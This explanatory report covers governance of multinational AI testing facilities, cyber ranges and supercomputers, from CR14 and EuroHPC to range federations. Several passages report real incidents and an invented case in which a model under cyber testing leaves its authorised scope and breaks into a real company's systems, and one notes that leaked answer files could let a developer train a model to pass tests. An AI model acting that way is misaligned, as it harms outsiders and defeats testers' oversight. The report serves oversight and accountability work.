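# Governing AI testing and computing facilities shared between countries

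## What a shared testing facility is and who takes part in it

A shared testing facility is a cyber range, an AI testbed or a computing centre that parties from more than one country use. Governments, AI developers and private testing firms use these facilities to find out what an AI model can do, including what harm it could do, often before the public gets access to it. They share facilities partly because there are too few of them. PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federation (CRF)* (2025), a leaflet from the European Union's scheme for joint defence projects, describes cyber ranges as essential but scarce, and uneven in what they can do. Pooling them is meant to get more use out of existing ones.

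Sharing also spreads responsibility across several bodies and legal systems. The computers may be in one country, the model may come from a company in another, and the people giving the instructions may work for a third country's government. The question of who is responsible for such a test became pressing in the summer of 2026, when two reports disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations. These were *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models.

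### Ranges, testbeds, computing centres and sandboxes

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI systems practise attack and defence, or are tested on these skills. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an interactive replica of an organisation's local network, connected to a simulated internet with its own web pages, browsers and email. The replica may combine real hardware with virtual machines, which are programs that imitate a whole computer.

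That description covers only the simulation. *Understanding Cyber Ranges* (2020), from the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), a Brussels association of companies, universities and public administrations, argues for including the platform as well. The platform is the software that sets up networks, imitates users and attackers, collects data and keeps score. On this view, the network a user meets on a given day is only a scenario, which is content that runs on the range. The wider definition is more useful for a shared facility, because one body can own the platform while another writes the scenario.

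*A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) traces the first publicly reported cyber range to the US Department of Defense, which began its National Cyber Range in 2009, a year after a serious breach of its classified networks. By 2020, education and research had overtaken defence and intelligence as a use for ranges. They made up 31 per cent of uses across the 44 ranges in the review, compared with 24 per cent for defence and intelligence and 24 per cent for business. Usually a red team attacked and a blue team defended, mostly to train the people on both sides.

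An AI testbed is equipment, software and data for testing AI systems under known conditions. The word had a narrower meaning in the older security literature. Ukwandu and colleagues found that testbeds mostly reproduced attacks on physical infrastructure such as electricity substations, while cyber ranges reproduced data centres and office networks, though the reviewers already saw the two converging. The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities show the present, broader sense, in which testing need not involve attacks. The European Commission describes them as large reference sites, open to technology providers across Europe, where companies can try out robots or AI software in realistic surroundings. The four facilities cover smart cities, health care, food and farming, and manufacturing. According to the Commission, they have sites in 16 member states and budgets of between €40 million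 and €60 million each.

A shared computing facility supplies processing power for whatever its users want to run, including AI tests. One example is LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, which has a consortium of eleven countries. According to CSC, the Finnish computing centre that houses LUMI, half the capacity goes to European researchers through an EU body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and the other half goes to the consortium's members.

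A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a scheme in which an authority supervises the trial of a new product under agreed legal conditions. It need not include any machines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs one for financial products, and the EU's AI Act provides for others. The name causes confusion because engineers already used "sandbox" for a technical barrier that isolates a program from the rest of a computer system.

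In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype platform on which Finnish companies and universities could try out AI together. It has access rights for each role, approval steps and a log of who did what. It also has a procedure for requesting processors, though it isn't yet connected to any real ones. They note that the platform is not a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act, which would need a supervising authority and a formally agreed plan. A testing facility can be combined with a regulatory sandbox, as in the testbeds described in Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026), which give companies access to real city infrastructure.

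Three Fujitsu researchers have tried to tidy up the vocabulary. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, ask of each arrangement what boundary it draws and what evidence comes out of it:

- A testbed fixes the infrastructure, so its results hold for the hardware, software and workload that the testers used and may not hold elsewhere.
- A cyber range draws a boundary around a network and yields records of attacks and of the defenders' responses. Those records cannot establish physical safety unless the range also models what a break-in does to physical equipment.
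- A regulatory sandbox draws a legal and procedural boundary and yields approvals, reports and guidance. It goes wrong when people mistake taking part for technical validation.

The framework uses "AI sandbox" as an umbrella term for any bounded test environment with monitoring, controls and records. It divides sandboxes into five overlapping types: simulations, digital twins (virtual copies linked to a real machine), security ranges, regulatory schemes, and environments for AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. It formally describes a sandbox by eight components: the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the inputs that the experimenter can vary, the monitoring, the means of intervening, the stored records, and the residual risk, which is whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. Much of the framework concerns robots and industrial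 plants, but residual risk applies directly to shared facilities, because what crosses the boundary may end up in another country.

### How testers run an AI model on a range

The basic cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which someone hides a short string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable machine, and the player has to break in and retrieve it. A program checks the returned string against the hidden one, so grading needs no judgement.

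These exercises are convenient but less realistic. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's own work, describes what they tend to leave out. Most use only Linux servers. The network is flat, so every machine can reach every other, and there are few false trails and rarely a monitoring system to avoid. Real intrusion involves a lot of tedious scouting, which competition players would not tolerate but which can reveal a lot about a model. AISI found that existing ranges suited human trainees or older kinds of AI, so it decided to build its own. It used physical servers that each run many virtual machines, which let its engineers mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and install defensive tools.

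One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company's internal network, and the model's task is to steal protected data from a database inside it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps under nine milestones, including scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

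In outline, a run begins with the tester giving the model an objective and a machine with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the test software executes the command and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. This can continue for up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the software condenses older parts of the record. The score depends on how many milestones the model has reached, so it shows partial progress that a single flag would miss.

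AISI's open-source testing framework, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. The model also runs separately from the machines that carry out its commands. This matters for governance because nothing in the design requires the model and those machines to be in the same country. The toolkit's guidance classifies isolation by which tools the model may use, whether it could break out into the computer that hosts the sandbox, and what it can reach over the network. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, have adopted parts of the toolkit, showing that testers can share software without sharing machines.

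Other ranges combine these functions differently. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents an open set of ranges with one toolchain that deploys the simulated network, runs the model, records its actions and checks the evidence that an attack succeeded.

Network access is the setting with the most obvious consequences for outsiders. ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist & List of European Providers* (2025), a form that buyers can send to suppliers, covers it in one line, on whether machines in the scenario may connect to the internet to download software. The possible answers are yes, no, and configurable for each scenario. There are legitimate reasons to allow access, since a real attacker has the internet too, and AISI had deliberately left it open in the test that went wrong.

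Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later testing it succeeded in six of ten, and in three of ten on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before. These scores show that a model with a foothold in a small, weakly defended network can complete a long attack on it, which is enough to make containment a serious concern. They do not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

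Testers often ask for a reduced-safeguard model, which the developer supplies with some of its misuse filters switched off. With the filters on, testers learn little from a refusal or a blocked command about what the underlying model could have done, and someone who later got around the filters could use its full abilities. A reduced-safeguard model still has its safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes uses in tests. The case for removing filters is strong, but it assumes that the range will contain the model. Anthropic says that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only with proper containment.

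### Who does what

Eight roles come up often. The funder pays, and the owner holds the rights to the machines or the platform. The host state is the country where the machines stand. The operator runs the facility from day to day. A testing vendor is a private firm that builds or runs test environments for developers or governments. The developer made the model. The tester sets the task, starts the run and interprets the result. Outsiders are people and organisations who have no part in the test but may still be affected by it, such as a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

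One body may hold several of these roles. AISI builds ranges, operates them and conducts the tests. Finland is both LUMI's host state and one of the countries that invested in it. In the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed, the company was both developer and tester, while a vendor, Irregular, supplied the environment. Vendors can also hold much of the underlying technology. In its list of providers, ECSO describes a firm named Talgen as the designer and licence holder of NATO's next-generation range platform.

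A tester who also operates the range can look up how the network is set up, while one who rents a range has to know what to ask the operator. The drawback of combining the two roles is that nobody from another organisation is watching.

### Three senses of jurisdiction

People discussing these facilities use "jurisdiction" in at least three senses, and their arguments go wrong when they switch between them.

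The plainest sense is territorial: where the machines stand. For LUMI that is Finland, whose police and courts can reach the building.

Another question is whose law binds the operator or supplier. That depends on where the organisation has its seat and on the contracts and licences it has accepted. CSC's *EuroHPC LUMI* gives Luxembourg as the seat of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which allocates half of LUMI's capacity, while the computer is in another country. A developer that supplies a model from abroad remains subject to its home country's law, wherever the commands take effect.

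The remaining sense concerns where the effects are felt. If a model publishes a harmful program on a public software registry, the program does damage wherever someone installs it. The parties can agree beforehand on where to put the machines and which law governs their contract, but not on where an accident will happen.

### An invented case with five countries

Suppose a developer in country A supplies a model with reduced safeguards. A vendor in B has designed the range, which runs on machines in C. A government institute in D sets the task and tells the model that it has no internet access, but one setting in the vendor's design has left a connection open. The model cannot reach its simulated target, so it finds a real company in E with a similar name, breaks in and copies customer data.

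| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it may well not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (A) | Which safeguards are off; who gets the model; often the power to cut off access | How the model behaved in training and earlier tests | How the vendor connected the network |
| Vendor (B) | The simulated network, its connections and the names of its fictional companies | How it intended the exercise to work | How this model behaves without its filters |
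| Operator of the machines (C) | Hardware and outgoing traffic | Where data is going, if it looks | Which connections belong to the test |
| Government tester (D) | The task, its scope, and when to start or stop | The purpose of the test and the record of the run | Whether its instructions match the real settings |
| Harmed company (E) | Its own systems | What its own logs show | That any test is taking place |

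Scope here means the systems and actions that the tester has authorised. The government of C, the host state, is not in the table and might not know of the test.

The open connection is plausible. Anthropic later counted four incidents, over seven runs, in which its models had wrongly been told that they had no internet access. The company in E may not find out for a long time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report had noticed nothing.

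Each of the four parties to the test could have prevented or shortened the break-in, but most of them would have needed information that someone else held. The operator in C could see traffic leaving for E but had no list of authorised targets to check it against. The institute in D had that list but may never have seen the traffic. If the institute ran its own range at home, as AISI does, it would have the list and could see the traffic, but this would better protect the company in E only if someone at the institute compared the two while the test was running.

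## Who owns and runs a shared facility

Whether anyone could have cut the connection in that invented case depends partly on who owned the machines and who was responsible for running them. A facility's founding documents usually specify both, and the details differ a good deal between four common arrangements. A government may own a range and lend it to allies, several governments may set up a centre by agreement, EU law may create a body to buy and own the machines, or a company may own the range and sell its use under contract.

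Legal personality is the capacity to own property, sign contracts and appear in court in one's own name. A facility without it needs another body to do these things for it.

### A national range that allies use

CR14 is a cyber range in Tallinn, Estonia. It opened in April 2019 as a centre under the defence ministry. The Estonian Ministry of Defence (2019) announced that the centre would serve Estonia's forces, NATO's Cyber Range, and allies and partners.

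CR14 became a separate legal person after a cabinet order of November 2020, the Estonian Government's *Volitus Sihtasutuse CR14 asutamiseks ja nõusolek riigivara üleandmiseks* (2020), authorised its founding as a state foundation and the transfer of state property to it. Its purposes are cybersecurity research, training, services and international cooperation, for defence and for work with both military and civilian uses. The defence ministry exercises the founder's rights. The state's contribution included equipment, itemised in the order's annex, the Estonian Government's *Sihtasutusele CR14 üleantava vallasvara (põhivara) nimekiri*. One network system had cost €129,366 in July 2020, while a device from 2014 had no book value left.

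An Estonian foundation has no members, so an ally that uses CR14 has no vote there and no membership to give up. Giving the foundation money or machines doesn't change this. Under Riigi Teataja's *Foundations Act*, the English text in Estonia's official gazette, someone who transfers assets to a foundation after its founding "does not acquire the legal status of a founder". The founder approves the statutes and names the first members of both the management board and the supervisory board. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Sihtasutuse CR14 põhikirja muudatuste heakskiitmine* (2024) shows that the power over statutes is still in use. In this order, the minister approved changes to CR14's statutes about six weeks after the supervisory board had accepted them.

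Norway and the United States have contributed to CR14's work, but neither became a founder by doing so. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Open Cyber Range* describes a platform on which companies can develop products and order exercises. The ministry and CR14 created it with one Estonian and one Norwegian university, and Innovation Norway, a Norwegian public agency, funded the project. CR14 also uses hardware and software that Estonia obtained for a classified range under a 2019 agreement with a US government agency. In the ministry's *Vara arvele võtmine* (2024), the Estonian minister decided how to deal with that property under Estonian rules on state assets. Norway and the United States may have secured rights in their own agreements.

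Cyber Coalition, a NATO exercise in defending networks, shows how this arrangement works in practice. *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025* (Fiorenza) reports that over 1,300 people took part, from 29 NATO countries, seven partner countries, the EU, industry and universities. Only about 200 of them were in Tallinn, so roughly 85 per cent used the facility remotely. The exercise ran from 28 November to 4 December 2025 and tested whether allies and partners could protect their networks and critical infrastructure from attack. They also practised NATO's scheme for supporting members during a cyber incident, for the first time as part of a larger exercise. Fiorenza mentions no AI system among the participants.

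NATO's Military Committee governs Cyber Coalition, and Allied Command Transformation, a NATO headquarters in the United States, leads it. Neither owns CR14, but NATO has a hold over the building because it has accredited CR14 to handle information up to the level of NATO Secret. Fiorenza reports that no other cyber centre has this accreditation. NATO could presumably end classified exercises there by withdrawing it, even though NATO has never had a board seat.

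### A centre that governments set up by agreement

Tallinn is also home to the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), which people easily confuse with CR14. The CCDCOE does research and training and organises Locked Shields, another annual exercise. Seven NATO countries and Allied Command Transformation signed its founding documents in 2008. NATO announced at the time that the centre would have a staff of 30, half of them specialists from the sponsoring countries.

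A NATO centre of excellence is founded on two memoranda of understanding and, despite its name, is not a branch of NATO. The NATO Space COE (2025) reports that its sponsoring nations signed an operational memorandum in January 2023, which set out the centre's structure and activities, and that a functional memorandum with Allied Command Transformation followed in June 2025. The parties to an operational memorandum can be ministries rather than states. Likumi.lv's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which founded a similar centre in Latvia, is between seven defence ministries and has sections on the programme of work, personnel and the role of the host, which NATO calls the framework nation. Such memoranda usually leave disputes to consultation between the parties, with no court to decide them, and let a nation withdraw on written notice.

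The centre's legal personality is less clear than CR14's. In October 2008 NATO's council made it an international military organisation under the Paris Protocol of 1952, a treaty on the status of allied headquarters. The protocol can protect such a body's property from seizure by local courts. But it gives NATO's supreme headquarters the capacity to make contracts and own property, so a smaller body generally has to act under delegated authority or leave contracts to its host.

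According to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, a steering committee approves the budget and yearly programme of work of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), and each sponsoring nation has one vote. Only NATO members can be sponsoring nations, but like-minded countries outside the alliance can join as contributing participants and take part in the committee's work. The committee meets twice a year, and its chair always comes from Estonia, the host nation.

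The committee can act faster. Savage's *Ukraine to join NATO CCDCOE* reports that in early 2022 the committee couldn't find a date for a virtual meeting on Ukraine's application, so it voted online. All 27 sponsoring nations agreed to admit Ukraine as a contributing participant, only about a week after Ukraine sent a letter confirming its interest. Because the vote was unanimous, we can't tell from it whether a single objection would have kept Ukraine out.

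In Locked Shields 2026, a live-fire exercise, teams defended simulated systems against attacks in real time. It had nearly 4,000 participants, about three times as many as Cyber Coalition. *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026), from the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), lists 5G networks, satellite management, power grids and electronic voting among the systems that teams had to protect. The agency's team worked with Norwegians and Icelanders and played from Lillehammer, Norway.

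The NCIA reports that this exercise gave participants an environment for testing new tools, including AI, but it names no AI system and gives no results. On that description, the exercise tested people and their procedures, and AI was one of the tools they tried out. AISI's evaluations differ because they test the model itself, with no other participants.

### A body under EU law

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which allocates half the capacity of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, has the most elaborate legal structure of the four. The European Union's 2021 founding regulation gives it legal personality and, in every EU country, the widest legal capacity that national law grants to any legal person. The undertaking is due to exist until the end of 2033. Its members are the EU, represented by the European Commission; the participating states, which include all 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland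 and some others; and private associations, whose chairs may attend board meetings but not vote.

EuroHPC is the sole owner of its most powerful supercomputers. It shares ownership of mid-range machines with public authorities from the countries that helped pay for them. The regulation requires EuroHPC to entrust the operation of each machine, of either kind, to a hosting entity, an organisation in an EU member state with the buildings and staff to run it. CSC is the hosting entity for LUMI. EuroHPC's governing board chooses the hosting entity after an open call, on criteria that include experience, cost, security and the quality of service to users. Five years or more after one of the most powerful machines passes its acceptance test, the board may transfer ownership to the hosting entity, which then pays EuroHPC the machine's remaining value.

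The board has one representative from the Commission and one from each participating state. They must try to reach consensus, and vote only if that fails. The EU always holds 50 per cent of the votes and has to cast them as a block. How the states divide the other 50 per cent, and how large a majority the board needs, depends on the decision:

- For general administration, such as admitting members, appointing the executive director or setting the terms of access, all participating states have equal votes. A decision needs the EU's vote and at least half of all the states' votes.
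- For plans to buy supercomputers and for the choice of hosting entity, only participating states that belong to the EU vote. A decision needs the EU and at least 55 per cent of those states, and they must have at least 65 per cent of the states' combined population.
- For launching a call for tenders, accepting a bid, or transferring, selling or scrapping a machine, each state's votes are in proportion to what it has contributed to that machine. A decision needs at least 75 per cent of all votes. (If EuroHPC bought the machine with private partners, the population rule above applies to its transfer, sale or scrapping.)
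- For research, skills and the linking of facilities, the board votes twice. The first round needs the EU and at least 55 per cent of the votes of all participating states, with equal votes for each. The second uses the population rule.

Suppose a top-end machine will cost €400 million to buy and run. The EU pays half, the most it may pay. The host state pays €120 million, a second country €50 million and a third €30 million. The board has to decide whether to accept a supplier's bid. The host is paying 60 per cent of the national money, so it gets 60 per cent of the states' 50 points.

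| Voter | Contribution | Votes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 million | 50 |
| Host state | €120 million | 30 |
| Second country | €50 million | 12.5 |
| Third country | €30 million | 7.5 |

The EU and the host together have 80 votes, more than the 75 needed, so they can accept the bid over the objections of the other two countries. If the host objects, the others have only 70 votes and the bid fails. Without the EU, the three countries have 50 votes and can't decide anything. The EU needs 25 votes from the states, half of their total, so a single country can block a bid only if it contributed more than half of the national money. Countries that contributed nothing to this machine have no votes, and a representative's absence has the same effect as a no vote.

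If the board were choosing the hosting entity for the same machine, these contributions would make no difference. The choice would need the support of the EU and at least 15 of the 27 member states, and those states would need a large enough combined population.

EU law applies first, both to EuroHPC and to its agreement with a hosting entity. On matters EU law does not cover, Luxembourg law applies to EuroHPC itself, because its seat is there, and the host state's law applies to the agreement. Disputes under the agreement go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. EuroHPC also has the EU's privileges and immunities, and under the regulation it is not liable for damage that a hosting entity causes in operating EuroHPC's machines.

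A member can leave EuroHPC on six months' notice, but it gets no refund and stays bound by obligations that EuroHPC took on before the notice. If money is left over when EuroHPC closes, only its members at that time share it. Countries that helped pay for machines under EuroHPC's previous regulation, from 2018, keep their votes on those machines even after leaving. EuroHPC has to close if the EU withdraws.

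In January 2026 the EU extended this system to AI gigafactories, sites large enough to train and run very large AI models. Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) divides the costs of these sites considerably differently. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, or promises to buy computing time of the same value. One or more participating states must at least match that. A consortium, which may include private companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. If the EU pays the full 17 per cent and the states exactly match it, the consortium pays 66 per cent of the capital cost.

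The consortium also designates the organisation that hosts and operates the site. If the EU helped pay for the hardware, EuroHPC owns the corresponding share for at least five years. The entity that signs for the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or organisations established there. In a note from the negotiations, the Council of the European Union (2025) recorded that governments had strengthened the safeguards on companies from non-participating states to protect the EU's security and autonomy.

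### A commercial range under contract

A company that owns a range has legal personality like any other company. Only its shareholders can vote, not its customers. The contract usually sets out which law governs it and how either side can end it. A private vendor has no immunity of its own.

Contracts of this type are rarely public, so it is hard to say what customers typically get for their money. Cybexer Technologies' *Estonia Builds Critical Information Infrastructure Cyber Range* gives some idea of how public money reaches a project in this market. The Tallinn firm makes virtual environments for cyber exercises. The project's €1.135 million budget came from the Estonian Research Council, through a programme funded by the state budget and an EU regional fund. The defence ministry was also involved, through one of its project managers. These details don't show who would hold the administrator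 accounts on the finished range or who would own its software.

Those points depend on what the customer has bought. If the vendor rents out time on a range in its own data centre, it keeps the machines and runs the software. If it installs the range on the customer's premises, the customer has the machines but may still depend on the vendor for updates and for knowledge of how the networks fit together. Licences also matter, because the firm that ECSO lists as licence holder for NATO's next-generation range platform has some control over that platform wherever the servers are.

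### The four forms side by side

| | CR14 | NATO cyber defence centre | EuroHPC | Commercial range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | Yes, as an Estonian foundation | Limited: full capacity lies with NATO's supreme headquarters | Yes, in every EU member state | Yes, as a company |
| Who pays | Estonia, with foreign money for some projects | Sponsoring nations | The EU, participating states and private members; for gigafactories, mostly the consortium | Customers and investors |
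| Who votes | Its boards; the ministry acts as founder | Sponsoring nations, one vote each | The EU (half) and participating states (half) | Shareholders |
| Who appoints the operator | CR14 is the operator, and its founder named the first boards | The centre runs its own activities under the steering committee | The governing board; for a gigafactory, the consortium | The company, or a customer that takes the range over |
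| Whose law | Estonian | The memoranda, with Estonian law for local matters | EU law, then that of Luxembourg or the host state | Usually whatever the contract names |
| Immunities | None of its own | Those of an international military organisation | Those of the EU | None |
| How a member leaves | It has no members; allies stop using it | Usually by written notice | Six months' notice | The contract expires or one side ends it |

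### Whether paying for a facility gives control of it

In EuroHPC, control of a facility depends partly on who pays for it. The more a state contributes to a machine, the more votes it has on which bid to accept. A member that fails to pay what it promised loses its votes until it pays.

Even at EuroHPC, votes only loosely match contributions. The EU has half the votes whether it pays half the cost of a top-end machine or 35 per cent of the cost of a mid-range one, the most it can pay for that type. If the €400 million machine in the example were mid-range, the EU would pay at most €140 million and the states at least €260 million, so the EU would have nearly twice as many votes per euro as the states. The gap is wider in a gigafactory. On questions about the site's public governance body, the EU and a single host state that each paid 17 per cent would have 50 votes each, so either could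 block the other, while the consortium that paid 66 per cent would have no vote on the board. The NATO centre doesn't weight votes by money.

Voting rights are also a poor guide to who physically controls the machines, because that control doesn't require a majority vote. EuroHPC may own a supercomputer, but the hosting entity controls access to the building, employs the staff and can switch off the power. The host state's police and inspectors can also enter the building, subject to any immunities that apply.

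A facility's technical administrator creates accounts, changes the firewall, reads the logs and stops programs. This role can be separate from physical custody, since an administrator can work from another country, as most of Cyber Coalition's participants did. The administrator can also be separate from the organisation whose name the facility carries. In a letter on protecting related networks, NATO (2022) described networks that belong to bodies with a NATO memorandum or that share premises with NATO bodies. Their cyber defence is a national or multinational responsibility, and NATO's centralised protection doesn't cover them, though a break-in would at least harm NATO's reputation. NATO conceded that it might not be able to change the memoranda of its centres of excellence straight away, so it asked the recipients to take security measures, whereas an administrator could have changed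 the settings directly.

Paying for a facility may not give a funder control over access to the site or its systems, but the funder can insist on conditions before it pays, and contracts and vetoes can then give it much of the control it lacks on site. EuroHPC does this systematically. It has to sign the hosting agreement before it starts buying the machine, when its bargaining position is strongest. The agreement has to cover liability, service quality, security and the accounting of computing time, and the hosting entity must send the board an audit report every January. The EU can even require direct access to EuroHPC's machines in an emergency, or in cases it considers essential for its security and defence.

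The gigafactory rules go further. Each site must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that paid for that site, which gets a lot of say in return for 17 per cent of the computing hardware. The consortium manages the site but needs the body's prior approval for access agreements with non-EU organisations that might raise security concerns, major changes to the site's ownership, finances or control (including moving critical equipment out of the EU), and any significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

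The reply is right about decisions that take weeks, but it falls short in an emergency. A funder with a good contract can influence who operates the facility, who may use it and what it is for, and CR14's foreign contributors could have negotiated something similar without becoming founders. In the invented case, though, a model was copying a real company's data through a connection that nobody knew was open. A right to approve access agreements would have applied months earlier, and an audit report would have arrived the following January, so the outcome depended on whether an administrator was watching the traffic and had permission to stop the run.

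A funder could also use the contract to require a live copy of the logs, a contact who answers at night, and a duty to halt any job on request. EuroHPC's regulation lists twelve matters that a hosting agreement must address. These do not include a duty to stop a user's job when the owner asks, but the parties may add one. Even with such a clause, the funder would still depend on staff at the hosting entity to answer the request and stop the job.

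## Linking facilities across borders and keeping each party's secrets

Governments that already own ranges can share them through a federation, which links the facilities so that people can use them together. Each facility keeps its own owner and operator.

An exercise that runs on three federated ranges needs the consent of all three operators, and each can withdraw its own part. With remote login, by contrast, participants share a single range. Everyone who joined Cyber Coalition 2025 from outside Tallinn was using the same one, and its operator could have ended the session for everyone. In a merger, one body takes over the facilities and the former operators lose their right to refuse.

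A federation can be as small as two countries. The Slovenian government's *Presentation of the Slovenian-Croatian Federation of Cyber Training Facilities* (2025) describes a project to connect the two countries' military ranges through SimSpace, a commercial range platform. Using one product on both sides saves a lot of translation work, but it also makes both armed forces dependent on the same vendor. A larger federation can't count on every member using the same product, so it needs a common language for describing exercises.

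### One exercise on the ACTING platform

ACTING, an EU-funded project, has been building such a language and a platform to go with it. CyLab's *Advanced European platform and network of Cybersecurity training and exercises centres* lists 28 partners from 13 member states, support from six defence ministries, and an end date of December 2026. Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *ACTING*, describe the platform, which has no range of its own, as a marketplace and coordination layer for ranges that other organisations run.

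In one of the three scenarios, an attacker manipulates satellite navigation signals, a ransomware attack follows, and satellite operators and ships' crews have to notice and respond. A navy might want to train on this scenario.

The navy's planner picks an exercise from a catalogue that range operators have published, or builds a new one by dragging virtual machines, network segments and access rules onto a canvas. The platform stores the exercise as structured text in a language called EDL-FG (Exercise Description Language – First Generation), so a program can check it for malformed entries before anyone deploys it. The file describes the machines and networks that the exercise needs, and includes a script of events and the responses that trainees should make. It also uses labels from public catalogues so that operators in two countries mean the same thing by them. For example, a phishing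 email can carry its code from MITRE ATT&CK, a list of attack techniques, and a second code for the weakness it exploits.

Each operator has registered what its range can do, how much capacity it has and when it is free. A component called the Service Broker searches this register for one range, or a combination of ranges, that fits the navy's request. If it finds a match, the platform issues an invoice, reserves the machines and forwards the request. If it finds none, it offers a ranked list of alternatives.

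The operators then activate the reserved machines on their own ranges. A translator has already turned the EDL-FG file into instructions that software can execute. The platform gives trainees and trainers access according to their roles. A scoring module at each range collects the data, links each action to a trainee's identity, and passes the results to a central module, which combines them across ranges.

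The central module learns what to count from a configuration file. In the example that Christou and colleagues print, one measure is the number of commands that the trainee ran in YAMCS, a program for controlling spacecraft. The file says which log holds the commands, gives 20 as the reference value and deducts points for every hint. Other measures cover how long something took, whether the trainee did things in the right order, and whether a task got done at all. Written answers have a formula of their own:

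score = 0.8 × similarity to a reference answer + 0.1 × spelling + 0.1 × clarity

A perfectly spelled answer with no resemblance to the reference would still earn 0.1.

Christou and colleagues implemented the three scenarios on the platform and show a trainee's scores for the satellite scenario, which is good evidence that the parts work together. They report no measurements of how long a deployment takes, how often it fails, or whether two ranges would give the same performance the same score, and they leave systematic evaluation to future work. The trainees are human. To test an AI model this way, the local module would have to record which version of the model acted and who started the run, since a trainee's name would no longer identify anyone responsible.

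The configuration file contains the reference solutions, which the central module needs to keep score. This is harmless in a course for naval officers, but in a test of an AI model, a developer who obtained the file could use the answers to train the model to pass.

### What each site still decides

ACTING's design and the documents of Europe's military federations suggest roughly the following division of powers, though a particular agreement could divide them differently.

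| Matter | Each site decides | The federation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Which machines to offer, and whether to activate a given exercise | Which countries and ranges may join |
| Security rules | Its firewall, staff clearances and national secrecy rules | The minimum for every site, and how users identify themselves |
| Logs | Who may read the raw records | Which scores and data go to the centre |
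| Priority | How much capacity to offer, and when | The shared register of reservations |
| Disconnection | When to cut its own link | When to exclude a user or a site from joint exercises |

Admission can be slow when the federation belongs to a larger political scheme. Switzerland, which isn't in the EU, wanted to join the Cyber Ranges Federations project, part of the EU defence scheme PESCO. EU governments agreed on 20 May in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/967* (2025). C4ISRNET's *Switzerland to expand EU defense ties with new cyber defense role* (2025) reported that two formalities remained: an invitation from Estonia, which coordinates the project, and an administrative arrangement with the EU on matters such as data exchange. The leaflet PESCO published that October still didn't list Switzerland.

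Logs and scores can reveal a ministry's weaknesses. If a central module grades the ministry's staff, the module's operator can see which attacks they miss. The ministry can limit this by keeping the raw records itself, but then nobody at the centre can check a surprising score against them.

The members have to agree separately on what happens when a defence ministry suddenly needs its own range back in a crisis, because reservations only determine who goes first in ordinary times.

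The power a site holds most firmly is the power to disconnect, since its staff can always unplug the cable. But disconnecting may not be enough to stop a federated test of an AI model. If the model runs in one country and its targets are on ranges in two others, an operator who cuts one link removes some of the targets while the model continues with the rest. Only someone who can stop the model can stop the whole test, so every site needs to know how to reach that person.

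### The European Defence Agency's federation and CITADEL Range

The European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states develop military capabilities together, began its federation in May 2017. Eleven countries signed: Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden (European Defence Agency, 2017). The Netherlands, Finland and Greece shared the lead.

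By July 2021, eight countries were taking part. The European Defence Agency's factsheet *Cyber Ranges Federation Project* (2021) no longer lists Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands or Portugal, so two of the three lead countries had left, while Italy had joined. The factsheet gives no budget. A memorandum of understanding sets the federation's terms of use, and member states lead the committee that manages the project. Countries without a range can also take part.

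The first phase produced a technical architecture and a legal and operational governance model, and ended with a live multinational demonstration in Helsinki in November 2019. In the second phase, from 2020, the members worked on a business case for AI in exercises, a formal language for defining exercises, and a shared scoring service. ACTING was still developing a similar language and scoring service in 2026.

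PESCO's project has the same aim and involves many of the same countries. In November 2024 PESCO recorded that the project had achieved no deliverables. The October 2025 leaflet lists some: an international community, shared knowledge, contact with related projects and help with funding applications. It gives 2026 as the completion year and mentions a permanent federation only as a criterion for success. European governments had shown by 2019 that they could connect their ranges for an exercise, but six years later their official papers still described a permanent service as a goal.

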